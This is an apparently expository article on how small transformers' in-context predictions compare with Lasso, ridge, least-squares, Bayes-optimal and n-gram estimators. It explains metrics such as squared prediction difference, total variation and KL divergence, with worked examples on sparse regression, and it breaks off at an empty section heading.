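# Comparing transformers' in-context predictions with Lasso, decision-tree, neural-network and n-gram estimators

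## Background: transformers that learn tasks from their prompts

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to learn a new task from examples in its prompt (the input it receives) while its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations, followed by another French word, will usually translate that word.

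It is hard to establish how a large language model learns a task from its prompt, because no one can write down the distribution of tasks in its training text. Researchers therefore study a small version of the problem. They choose a family of mathematical tasks, generate prompts from it by computer, and train a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) only on these prompts. For many such tasks, statisticians already have a procedure, such as the Lasso for regression problems in which only a few inputs matter, or counting for random sequences. Researchers can then measure how closely the transformer's predictions match those of the known procedure.

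### Prompts, transformers and fresh tasks

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the version that much later work has copied. Their prompt has the form

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), xₖ₊₁

where each x is a list of numbers (20 of them in the main experiments) and f is a function that the network has to work out from the k examples. The last input is the query, and the correct answer is f(xₖ₊₁). With sequence tasks the prompt is simpler still: a string of tokens, which are symbols from a small alphabet, and the network predicts the next one.

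A transformer uses a stack of layers to turn a sequence of vectors into another sequence of the same length. The characteristic step in each layer is attention, in which the layer computes three vectors for every position, called its query, key and value. The product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function converts the scores for each query into positive weights that sum to one, and the query's position receives the weighted average of the value vectors. Usually several attention operations, called heads, run in parallel in a layer. A small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. The model that Garg and colleagues used had 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

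In this design, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. One pass through the network therefore gives a prediction after zero examples, one example, two examples and so on, so a single set of test prompts is enough to plot the whole error curve, which shows average error against the number of examples.

For every training prompt, the experimenter draws a new function f at random, draws new inputs, and computes the outputs. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the expected value of

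1/(k+1) · Σᵢ ℓ( M(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁), f(xᵢ₊₁) ), with i running from 0 to k,

where M is the transformer and ℓ is a loss such as the squared error. The set of functions together with the probability distribution over them is the task family; in Bayesian terms the distribution is the prior. The distribution matters as much as the set. Linear functions with dense random weights and linear functions with mostly zero weights are different task families, a convention that Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, state explicitly, even though every sparse linear function is also a linear function.

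The network must be computing something from the prompt, not simply recalling functions stored during training. Garg and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, so training covered 32 million linear functions. They calculated that picking the best of these for each test prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The trained network's error was below 0.001 with 40 examples.

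### Estimators

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. The best-known estimator, least squares, chooses the weight vector w that minimises Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² over the examples, then predicts w·x for a new input x. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the usual convention is to choose the shortest. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the sum of squares, which pulls the weights towards zero.

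A learning algorithm maps a dataset and a query to a prediction, and so does a transformer with fixed weights. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) write a learning algorithm as a function A that takes a dataset D and returns a predictor A(D), and they use the same notation for the transformer and for textbook methods. An experimenter can give both the same prompt and measure how far apart their predictions are. A named procedure used for this comparison is called a reference estimator.

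The comparison is easy to run because it needs no access to the network's internals. But matching predictions don't establish that the network and the estimator work the same way, because two quite different computations can give the same predictions for the same prompts.

### Why training favours the Bayes-optimal predictor

There is a reason to expect a particular answer before running any experiment. Take one prompt and consider all the tasks in the family that could have produced it. Bayes' rule gives each of them a probability given the prompt, the posterior. For squared loss, the expected loss of a prediction ŷ on this prompt splits in two:

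E[(y − ŷ)² | prompt] = Var(y | prompt) + (ŷ − E[y | prompt])²

The network does not affect the first term. The second is zero exactly when ŷ equals the posterior mean E[y | prompt], which is the answer averaged over all tasks, weighted by their posterior probability. The posterior mean therefore minimises the sum of the two terms for every prompt, so it also minimises the average over prompts, which is the training objective. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call the average of the first term the posterior variance and the average of the second the Bayes gap. Only more examples in the prompt can reduce the posterior variance, while a better network or more training can reduce the Bayes gap.

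A posterior mean may not resemble any single task's output. If half of the remaining probability is on tasks that output +1 and half is on tasks that output −1, the best prediction under squared loss is 0.

A similar argument applies when the network outputs a probability distribution q and the loss is −log q(y). The expected loss equals the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution p (the distribution of the answer, averaged over the posterior) plus the KL divergence from p to q. The entropy does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q = p. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) derives this for prompts of input-output pairs, and *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses the same identity for token sequences. Minimizing the log loss therefore gives the whole distribution p, rather than only its mean, as with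 the squared loss. The optimal predictor in either case is called the Bayes-optimal predictor.

The best prediction of a coin toss depends on the prior over the coin's possible biases as well as on the tosses seen so far. Suppose the coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. After one head, the optimal forecast of another is 0.68; after ten heads in a row it is almost 0.8, and it will never go higher. If instead every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the forecasts are 0.67 after one head and 0.92 after ten.

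Feder and Urbanke trained a separate two-layer transformer on each of these two coin families and tested both on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the model trained on the two-bias family had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other model's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was nearly equal, at 2.290 bits, but Feder and Urbanke warn that agreement in loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior.

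### Why a trained network may stop elsewhere

The argument above shows only which of all possible predictors minimizes the loss. A given network may be unable to represent that predictor, or training may fail to find it.

Limited depth is one obstacle to computing the exact predictive distribution. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, studied Gaussian process regression, in which the task is a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. They constructed weights for a simplified form of attention that make each layer carry out one step of an iterative solver. The error in the posterior mean and variance shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, but some error remains at any fixed depth. The construction shows only what a network could do, but the networks they trained also came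 closer to the exact distribution as they got deeper.

Data are another. For a stripped-down transformer that averages over its examples with equal weights, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the expected Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

up to logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features the network learns, N the number of training prompts, p their length, d the size of one example (input plus output), and α measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction varies with the prompt. More features shrink the first term and inflate the second, so a bigger network only pays off if the training data grow with it.

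In one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, each token encoded a pair of symbols from two independent Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Increasing the transformer from two layers to four, with the same number of training sequences, reduced its largest gap to the Bayesian predictor from 0.124 bits per token to between 0.04 and 0.05.

A transformer's in-context predictions also depend on when training stops. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on Markov chains. The models first guessed uniformly, then predicted from single-token frequencies, and then, fairly abruptly, from pairs of tokens. An experimenter who stopped early would find that the predictions very closely fit an estimator that no longer fits once training is complete. The target also changes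 if the training tasks come from a finite pool instead of being drawn afresh, because the loss then favours the Bayes-optimal predictor for that pool.

Panwar and colleagues conjecture that when a network is too small for Bayesian prediction, gradient descent on the prompt's examples may be the best approximation it can compute. This might explain some of the departures from Bayesian prediction. Their support is indirect and comes from earlier work, which found that the solutions of gradient-trained networks correlate well with Bayesian predictions. If they are right, evidence that a network matches gradient descent conflicts less than it seems to with evidence that it matches the Bayes-optimal predictor.

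### The linear-regression precedent

Researchers first studied plain linear regression, the easiest case, in which the outputs are y = w·x with w drawn from a normal distribution. Without noise, least squares is optimal, and in 20 dimensions it reaches zero error at 20 examples. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained had an error of 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. Nearest-neighbour averaging and another simple method did far worse.

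Two predictors can have the same error but give different answers, so Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions themselves, using 8-dimensional inputs. The average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares, scaled by the dimension, stayed below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours and single steps of gradient descent matched the transformer clearly less well. The agreement with least squares extended to prompts with fewer than 8 examples, where many weight vectors fit the data and the transformer's predictions resembled those of the shortest one.

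They then added noise of variance σ² to the outputs and drew the weights with variance τ². The posterior mean then has a closed form, ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². This allows a sharper test because the theory fixes λ in advance. At every noise level they tried, the Bayes-optimal ridge penalty best matched the transformer's predictions.

In the noiseless problem, the predictions of single-layer transformers were closest to those of one step of gradient descent, though still not close in absolute terms. Transformers with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

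Transformers match least squares only to limited precision. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) found that on noiseless problems with more equations than unknowns, their best transformers levelled off at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, with hardly any gain from 32 to 64 layers. Gradient descent run to convergence is nearly a million times more accurate. An error of 10⁻⁸ is negligible in statistical practice, but the plateau is evidence against the network running the textbook algorithm, since an iterative algorithm would keep improving with each further step.

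### Four harder families

Four other task families raise the same question in less convenient form. The first three come from Garg and colleagues, with 20-dimensional inputs.

- **Sparse regression:** the function is linear, but only 3 of its 20 weights differ from zero.
- **Decision trees:** the function asks four yes-or-no questions in turn, each about the sign of one input coordinate, and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches.
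- **Small neural networks:** the function is itself a network, with random weights and one layer of 100 hidden units.
- **Markov chains:** every sequence comes from its own random table of transition probabilities, and the task is to forecast the next token.

In linear regression the standard estimator is also the Bayes-optimal predictor, but this is not true of the Lasso in sparse regression. The Lasso's prediction is not the posterior mean for this family of tasks, so minimizing the training loss would not lead a transformer to reproduce it exactly. The Lasso also has no closed form, but a computer can solve it by iteration. The posterior mean requires a sum over every possible choice of active inputs. With exactly 3 active inputs out of 20 there are 1,140 choices, which is manageable, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of candidate effects. *LinearPFN* (2026)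 trains a transformer to select variables in regression for this reason.

Decision trees lack a reliable reference estimator. The usual methods for learning them are heuristics, and Garg and colleagues remark that the conditions under which these work are poorly understood, so a transformer that disagrees with them may be better. For small neural networks, the natural reference is a network of the same shape trained on the prompt's examples, but its predictions depend on the step size, the number of steps and the random starting point, so there is no single reference estimator. Averaging over all networks that fit the examples would avoid this dependence, but it is intractable, as it is for most priors.

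Markov chains are the exception. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the optimal prediction comes from counting how often each token followed the current one earlier in the prompt, adding one to each count, and normalising. Edelman and colleagues note a small discrepancy due to how the first token is drawn, which shrinks as the sequence gets longer. The difficulty returns when the length of the chain's memory is unknown.

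When Panwar and colleagues cannot compute the exact Bayesian answer, they approximate it by random sampling from the posterior. If the sampling fails to converge, they use strong conventional methods instead. In one experiment, they use another transformer, trained on the full task family, in place of the Bayes-optimal predictor. This is practical, but the comparison would not reveal a shortcoming that both transformers share.

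## Measuring the distance between a model and an estimator

An experimenter can test whether a transformer predicts like a given estimator by comparing their errors, meaning how far each prediction is from the true answer, or by comparing their predictions with each other, which does not require the true answer. Error curves are more familiar, but only comparing the predictions measures agreement directly.

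### Numerical predictions

For tasks with numerical outputs, Akyürek and colleagues defined the squared prediction difference between two learning algorithms A₁ and A₂ as

SPD(A₁, A₂) = E[ (A₁(D)(x′) − A₂(D)(x′))² ]

Here D is a random set of examples, x′ is a random query, and A(D)(x′) is the prediction that algorithm A makes for x′ after receiving D. Either algorithm can be the transformer. The distance is in squared units of the output, so it needs a scale. With standard normal weights and inputs in d dimensions, the outputs have variance d, so Akyürek and colleagues divided by d. A predictor that always outputs zero is then at a distance of 1 from the truth.

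Their other measure, the implicit linear weight difference, compares weights instead of outputs. The experimenter gives two algorithms the same examples and collects each one's predictions ŷᵢ on many further inputs x′ᵢ. For each algorithm, the experimenter then finds the weight vector ŵ that minimises Σ(ŷᵢ − w·x′ᵢ)². The measure is the squared distance between the two vectors, ‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖², averaged over example sets.

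If both predictors are linear and the inputs are standard normal, this gives the same number as the squared prediction difference, because E[((w₁ − w₂)·x)²] = ‖w₁ − w₂‖². If they are not linear, each prediction is its best linear fit plus a remainder r, and the remainder is uncorrelated with every input coordinate. For a given example set, then,

E[(difference in predictions)²] = ‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖² + E[(r₁(x) − r₂(x))²]

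The implicit weight difference compares only the best linear fits to two predictors. If one predictor outputs x₁² and another outputs −x₁², where x₁ is the first input coordinate, the best linear fit to each is zero everywhere. Their implicit weight difference is therefore 0, although their squared prediction difference is E[4x₁⁴] = 12. The best linear fit is also zero for a decision tree that returns +1 when two coordinates have the same sign and −1 otherwise. For trees and neural networks, then, a small implicit weight difference is weak evidence that a model matches the estimator.

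Even linear regression requires some caution, because the transformer's predictions are not always linear in the query. Akyürek and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the predictions a linear function of the query could explain. The predictions were not purely linear when there were fewer examples than dimensions, but they became more linear as examples were added.

### Forecasts of the next token

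In sequence tasks, each prediction is a probability distribution over the alphabet. Two common distances between distributions p and q are

L1(p, q) = Σₛ |p(s) − q(s)|

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₛ |p(s) − q(s)|

The second is the total variation distance. It runs from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 for forecasts with no token in common, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of tokens. The L1 distance is twice as large, which matters when comparing numbers from different papers.

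The KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log( p(s)/q(s) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the expected extra log loss from predicting tokens with the distribution q when they come from p. As *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes, it is not a true distance, because swapping p and q can change its value and it does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when one of the forecasts comes from plain counting. Suppose the alphabet is A, B, C, and the current token has occurred four times before, followed by A three times and by B once. Plain counting gives the forecast (0.75, 0.25, 0), while Laplace smoothing gives (0.571, 0.286, 0.143). Their total variation distance is 0.18. The KL divergence from the plain forecast to the smoothed one is 0.17 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the term for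 C is 0.143 · log(0.143/0).

Like the smoothed forecast, a transformer's forecast gives every token some probability, because its final layer is a softmax. The divergence from the transformer to the plain counts is therefore infinite whenever some token has not yet followed the current context, and one such prompt makes the average infinite. These prompts are common when the context is several tokens long, because exact repeats are rare. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about unsmoothed counting. If the context has never occurred before, plain counting gives no forecast.

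Adding a small constant to each count makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the constant. In the example, the divergence from the Laplace forecast to the counts is 0.79 nats with a constant of 0.001 and 1.78 nats with 0.000001. The total variation distance is 0.18 in both cases. The choice of constant therefore needs a justification, such as the prior of the task family.

Another option is to use total variation distance instead of KL. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) used it to compare language models with count-based rules that gave most tokens zero probability. Nguyen chose it because it is symmetric and bounded, so a few extreme cases cannot dominate the average. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) also point out that it can be estimated where KL is infinite.

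Nguyen also considered the largest difference in probability on any single token, but this measure fails when both forecasts are spread over many tokens. If p is uniform over 500 tokens and q is uniform over 500 others, the largest difference is 0.002, though the forecasts do not overlap.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance (TV). Pinsker's inequality, which *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses in its proofs, gives TV ≤ √(KL/2) with KL in nats. For example, an average divergence of 0.01 bits per token limits the average TV to about 0.06. The converse is false, because a token with probability 0.001 under p and zero under q adds almost nothing to the TV but makes KL(p‖q) infinite.

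These distances all compare forecasts of one token, and distances between whole sequences can be far larger. Coins with biases 0.50 and 0.55 differ by 0.05 in total variation on a single toss, but by about 0.89 over sequences of 1,000 tosses. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) reports the same effect for transformers trained on the same distribution from different random seeds, so it also gives the average distance per token. That average is usually more useful for comparing a model with an estimator.

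### What an error comparison can show

Suppose that the task has no noise. On a given prompt, let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the two predictors, with mean squares a and b. The true answer cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other, so

SPD = E[(e₁ − e₂)²] = a + b − 2E[e₁e₂]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[e₁e₂] lies between −√(ab) and √(ab). It follows that

(√a − √b)² ≤ SPD ≤ (√a + √b)²

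The root-mean-square difference is a distance between functions, so the triangle inequality applies to the two predictors and the true function.

Two predictors can have the same error curve whether or not their predictions agree. Suppose both miss the true answer by 0.316 on every prompt, so each has a squared error of 0.1. If they always miss on the same side, their predictions are identical and the squared prediction difference is 0. If they always miss on opposite sides, it is 0.4, four times the squared error of either. If their errors are unrelated, it averages 0.2.

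If the errors are 0.1 and 0.4, the squared prediction difference must be between 0.1 and 0.9, so the predictions differ. Any difference in error means that the predictions differ, though they can also differ when the errors are equal.

The two bounds coincide when one of the errors is zero, as it is for least squares in noiseless linear regression once there are as many examples as dimensions. From then on, the errors that Garg and colleagues measured for their transformer are also its squared prediction differences from least squares, and from any other method that has found the true function by then. Telling good estimators apart therefore requires shorter prompts, on which the errors are still large. Akyürek and colleagues accordingly used prompts with fewer examples than dimensions when they compared ridge penalties.

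If the answers contain noise of variance σ², both measured errors include it, and the experimenter should subtract σ² from each before applying the bounds.

KL divergence has no such bound, since it does not obey the triangle inequality, but equal scores still don't imply equal forecasts. For a fair coin, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 for heads have the same expected log loss but are 0.2 apart in total variation. So when Edelman and colleagues saw a partly trained transformer's loss level off at the loss of single-token counting, they also measured the KL divergence between the transformer's forecasts and those from counting. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the same procedure with four candidate predictors.

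### When the reference is Bayes-optimal

Equal errors do establish agreement if the reference estimator is the Bayes-optimal predictor. Let B be its prediction and M the transformer's. In the earlier split of the expected squared loss, both have the same variance term, so the difference between their losses is

E[(M − y)²] − E[(B − y)²] = E[(M − B)²]

The left side is the transformer's excess error, the vertical gap between the two error curves. The right side is the squared prediction difference. If the transformer's error is 0.12 and the Bayes-optimal error is 0.10, the squared prediction difference is 0.02. For an arbitrary reference with an error of 0.10 on a noise-free task, the triangle bounds would allow a squared prediction difference anywhere from 0.0009 to 0.44.

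With log loss, the excess is likewise the average of KL(B‖M), with the Bayesian forecast first.

The identity holds only on the training distribution. In some tests, Feder and Urbanke fix parameters that varied during training, so the Bayesian predictor is no longer optimal for the test sequences. A transformer can then have a lower loss than the Bayesian predictor, and the gap between their losses is no longer a divergence.

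The identity also requires the exact Bayes-optimal predictor. For any other reference R, subtracting one instance of the identity from another gives

E[(M − y)²] − E[(R − y)²] = SPD(M, B) − SPD(R, B)

In comparisons with the Lasso or tree learners, a gap of zero means only that the transformer and the reference are equally far from the optimum, perhaps in different directions. A negative gap means that the transformer is closer.

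If the Bayes-optimal error is known, subtracting it from both a and b gives narrower triangle bounds, with B in place of the truth. Two predictors with an error of 0.1 each can have a squared prediction difference of up to 0.4, but if the Bayes-optimal error is 0.09, the limit falls to 0.04.

Computing both sides of the identity on the training distribution is a useful check on the reference. If they differ by more than sampling error, the reference is not the Bayes-optimal predictor for those prompts, perhaps because of a bug or a poor approximation. The excess loss is usually the noisier estimate because it depends on which outcomes occurred. Feder and Urbanke reduce this noise by testing both predictors on the same sequences and averaging the per-sequence differences.

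### Controls

A distance of 0.01, or of 0.2, has no meaning until the experimenter has measured some other distances on the same prompts.

The transformer's distance from a trivial predictor gives the upper end of the scale. The trivial predictor can be one that always answers zero for regression, or a uniform forecast for sequences. If the transformer is hardly closer to the proposed estimator than to the trivial one, the match is poor. Distances from other plausible estimators are more informative still. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, gave transformers strings from random finite automata, which are machines that move between a few states and emit a symbol at each move. The forecasts of a 12-layer transformer were 0.21 in total variation from those of a 3-gram model. That distance would be hard to interpret alone, but the transformer was 0.31 from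 a standard algorithm that tries to infer the automaton, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. It was closest, at 0.16, to a small network trained to combine n-gram frequencies. Comparing errors alone would not have revealed that the transformer was closer to the n-gram methods than to the truth.

The reference estimator's predictions may also vary between runs, as a neural network's do when training starts from different random weights. If they vary independently around their mean with variance v, the squared difference between two runs is 2v on average, but only v between a run and a transformer that predicts exactly the mean. A transformer can therefore be closer to each run than the runs are to each other, and averaging many runs gives a better target.

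An experimenter can tune the reference estimator's penalty or step size to minimise either its error or its distance from the transformer. Minimising error tests whether the transformer behaves like a well-tuned version of the method, while minimising distance tests whether it behaves like any version of it. On the prompts used for tuning, minimising distance will always give a distance at least as small as minimising error does, so the experimenter should measure the final distance on new prompts.

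This applies even more when there are many candidates. For each prediction of a language model trained on children's stories, Nguyen picked the closest of up to 378 n-gram rules built from the model's training data. The chosen rule and the model had the same most likely next token 78% of the time. A single rule fixed in advance, which used the longest context of up to seven tokens that occurred in the training data, agreed with the model's top choice 56.7% of the time. Because the method does not predict which rule will fit, Nguyen presents the 78% figure as a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation.

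The distance between two transformers trained in the same way from different seeds is another useful benchmark. If their forecasts are a distance v apart in total variation, then by the triangle inequality any estimator's forecast must be at least v/2 from at least one of theirs. Conversely, Nguyen found that in contexts where five training runs gave similar forecasts, some n-gram rule usually fitted well, even if the context was rare in the training data.

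Such differences between runs do not always shrink as the models improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between language models that differed only in their seed. The divergence fell while the models were learning overall word frequencies, then rose sharply as they began to use context, even though their loss improved throughout. Larger models later grew more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

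A single training run can also be unrepresentative. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), two of the nine reseeded versions of a 410-million-parameter model were far from the rest, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. A result from one transformer could come from such an outlier. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of the distance over five independently trained models for each number of examples in the prompt.

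A comparison needs separate results for each prompt length because an average over lengths mixes easy and hard cases. On noiseless tasks, every good estimator's predictions match the true values on long prompts, so adding long prompts to the test set lowers the average distance even though the model matches the estimator no better at any given length.

Even at a single length, a small average can hide large disagreements. An average squared prediction difference of 0.01 could mean that the predictions differ by 0.1 on every prompt, or that they are identical on 99% of prompts and differ by 1 on the rest. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of prompts can have a squared difference of 0.1 or more, but the average doesn't show whether these exceptions are scattered or all of one kind. Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models trained from different seeds agreed well on frequent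 tokens, but on rare tokens they were further apart at the end of training than at the start.

The remedy is to report the distance separately for the kinds of prompt on which the estimators are most likely to differ. For Markov chains, these include prompts whose last token does not appear earlier in the prompt, which Feder and Urbanke score separately.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

A transformer that passes all these checks gives nearly the same outputs as the reference estimator on prompts like those in the test, which can be enough to predict its errors on such prompts. The checks don't directly measure how it behaves on other kinds of prompts or how it computes its answers.

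Ridge regression shows why matching predictions do not reveal the steps a model takes to compute them. Its weights can be computed by starting from an arbitrary vector and taking many small steps of gradient descent, or by maintaining the inverse of a matrix and updating it exactly as each example arrives, using the Sherman–Morrison formula. Both methods lead to the same weights and so to the same predictions. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a single step of either method, and that stacking layers extends this to several steps. If one network ran enough steps of gradient descent and another ran the exact updates, their squared prediction difference would be close to zero on every prompt, and we could not reliably tell them apart from their outputs.

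Evidence about the steps a transformer takes has to come from inside the network. For linear regression, Akyürek and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover two quantities from the transformer's hidden states: XᵀY, the sum of the inputs weighted by their outputs, and the least-squares weight vector. The first became readable at about layer 7 and the second at about layer 12, the same order as in a textbook calculation. Probes did much worse on a control transformer trained with the same weight vector in every prompt, which didn't need to infer the weights from its examples. But nonlinear probes recovered both quantities better than linear ones, whereas the constructions in the proofs store their intermediate results linearly. The trained network may therefore compute the same quantities as the textbook methods without following either construction.

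## Sparse regression against the Lasso

Sparse regression is the closest of the harder families to plain linear regression, and its standard reference estimator is the Lasso. Garg and colleagues generated each task by drawing 20 weights from a standard normal distribution and setting 17 of them, picked at random, to zero. The inputs are also standard normal, and the outputs contain no noise. An estimator has to work out which three inputs affect the output, and by how much.

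A transformer trained on this family has about the same error as the Lasso. Their predictions can still differ greatly, although some later papers treat the two as making the same predictions. This family also has a far better reference estimator than the Lasso, and the transformer performs far worse than that estimator on short prompts.

### How the Lasso works

Put the k example inputs in the rows of a matrix X and their outputs in a vector y. The Lasso picks the weight vector w that minimises

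1/(2k) · ‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression's squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it makes small weights smaller without removing them. The absolute value keeps the same slope all the way down to zero, and as a result the Lasso's solution often has many weights at exactly zero.

The experimenter has to choose the Lasso's penalty weight, α. Garg and colleagues tried 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and kept 0.01, which gave the lowest error on prompts with 10 examples. A different α might have given a lower error at other prompt lengths.

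A simple iterative solver for the Lasso is proximal gradient descent, which for this problem also goes by the name ISTA (iterative soft-thresholding algorithm). Each step moves the weights downhill on the squared error and then pulls every weight towards zero by a fixed amount:

u = w + (η/k) · Xᵀ(y − Xw)

new wⱼ = sign(uⱼ) · max(|uⱼ| − ηα, 0)

Here η is the step size. The second line is the soft threshold, and it sets any weight smaller than ηα to zero.

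Suppose a prompt has three input coordinates and two examples, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), both with output 2, and the true weights are (2, 0, 0). The Lasso iteration starts from zero with η = 0.5 and a strong penalty, α = 1. The first gradient step gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), because the first coordinate is active in both examples and the others in only one each. Subtracting the threshold of 0.5 leaves (0.5, 0, 0). Further steps raise the first weight to 0.75, then 0.875, and eventually towards 1, so the Lasso finds the right input but the penalty halves its weight from 2 to 1.

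With α = 0.01 the solution is (1.99, 0, 0), which is almost exactly right, but the same method now needs about 400 steps to reach it. After 12 steps it is at (1.34, 0.64, 0.64), very close to the least-squares answer of (1.33, 0.67, 0.67), the shortest weight vector that fits both examples. An experimenter who stops the solver early would therefore be comparing the transformer with something closer to least squares than to the Lasso.

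### Similar errors, unmeasured predictions

With 5 examples, the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained had an error of 0.58 and the Lasso had an error of 0.62, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With 10 examples, the errors were 0.09 and 0.08. Least squares, which doesn't use sparsity, has expected errors of 0.75 with 5 examples and 0.50 with 10, so the transformer clearly exploits sparsity.

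The errors alone do not show that the transformer and the Lasso make equal predictions. The triangle bound, which limits how far apart two predictors can be given their errors, allows a squared prediction difference anywhere from about 0.0003 to 0.34 at 10 examples, and from 0.0007 to 2.4 at 5 examples. If the errors at 10 examples were uncorrelated, the difference would be 0.17, twice as large as either error. For a difference of 0.01 or less, they would need a correlation of at least 0.94.

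A literature search found no study that directly measured the difference between a trained transformer's predictions and the Lasso's. Some researchers nevertheless describe a closer match than the measured errors support. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, write that the model "learns to reproduce the predictions" of statistical models, and include sparse linear functions among their examples. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, say that both the fitted functions and the predictive power match those of standard methods, including the Lasso.

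To make the missing measurement, an experimenter would only need to run the Lasso to convergence on fresh prompts and compute the squared difference between its predictions and the transformer's. The Lasso penalty would need to be tuned separately at each prompt length, on a grid finer than factors of ten.

The most informative prompts are those on which the Lasso selects the wrong inputs. If the transformer makes the same errors as the Lasso on these prompts, that is much stronger evidence of a match than if its errors are only the same size.

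### Searching every set of inputs

There are 1,140 possible sets of three active inputs, or supports, so a computer can try them all. For each support, it fits the outputs by least squares using only those three inputs and checks whether the fit is exact.

The true support always fits the examples exactly. With up to three examples, every other support also fits exactly, because three adjustable weights can satisfy up to three equations. With four examples, the true support is almost surely the only one that fits.

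Each input coordinate gives a column of four numbers, its values in the four examples. The three columns of a wrong support span only a three-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space of possible outputs. A wrong support also lacks at least one active input, whose column is an independent normal vector, and that input's contribution puts y outside the subspace with probability one. There are only 1,139 wrong supports, so the probability that any of them fits is zero. Once the support is known, the examples determine its three weights.

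The small prompt above shows the same thing with one non-zero weight and two examples. The columns of the three coordinates are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and only the first is a multiple of the outputs (2, 2).

So the Bayes-optimal predictor has zero error from four examples on. With one to three examples it has to average over supports. Let X_S be the columns of X that belong to support S, and w_S the shortest weight vector on S that fits the examples. The optimal prediction for a query x is then

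Σ_S p_S · (w_S·x), with p_S proportional to det(X_S X_Sᵀ)^(−1/2) · exp(−‖w_S‖²/2)

A similar average is optimal at every prompt length when the outputs contain noise of variance σ². The weight vector w_S is then the ridge estimate on S with penalty σ², and p_S is proportional to the density of y under a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance X_S X_Sᵀ + σ²I.

The table compares this reference with the errors that Garg and colleagues measured for the transformer and the Lasso. The expected least-squares error with k examples is 1 − k/20, which follows from the dimensions alone.

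| Predictor | Error, 5 examples | Error, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |
| Least squares, shortest solution | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Transformer | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Exhaustive search (Bayes-optimal) | 0 | 0 |

At 5 examples, the transformer and the Lasso are both far from the optimum. The Bayes-optimal predictor has zero error from four examples on, so the transformer's errors in the table are also its squared prediction differences from that predictor. In Wakayama and Suzuki's terms, the posterior variance is zero and all the remaining error is Bayes gap. The linear-regression results can fairly be called Bayes-optimal, within limited precision, but this transformer is not Bayes-optimal on this family.

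With four examples, limited numerical precision could explain a network's error. Of the 1,139 wrong supports, 680 share no input with the true one, and on average about five of these fit all four outputs to within 1% of an output's standard deviation. A network that computes residuals only to that precision could not reliably rule them out. With five examples the average falls to 0.03, so limited precision cannot explain an error of 0.58.

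Training prompts grew to 41 examples, and the loss gave equal weight to the prediction at each position, including those after only a few examples. A network that had found the exhaustive search would therefore have had a visibly lower loss. The network may have been too small to represent such a search, or gradient descent may not have found it. The reported errors do not distinguish between these explanations.

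### What a transformer can represent

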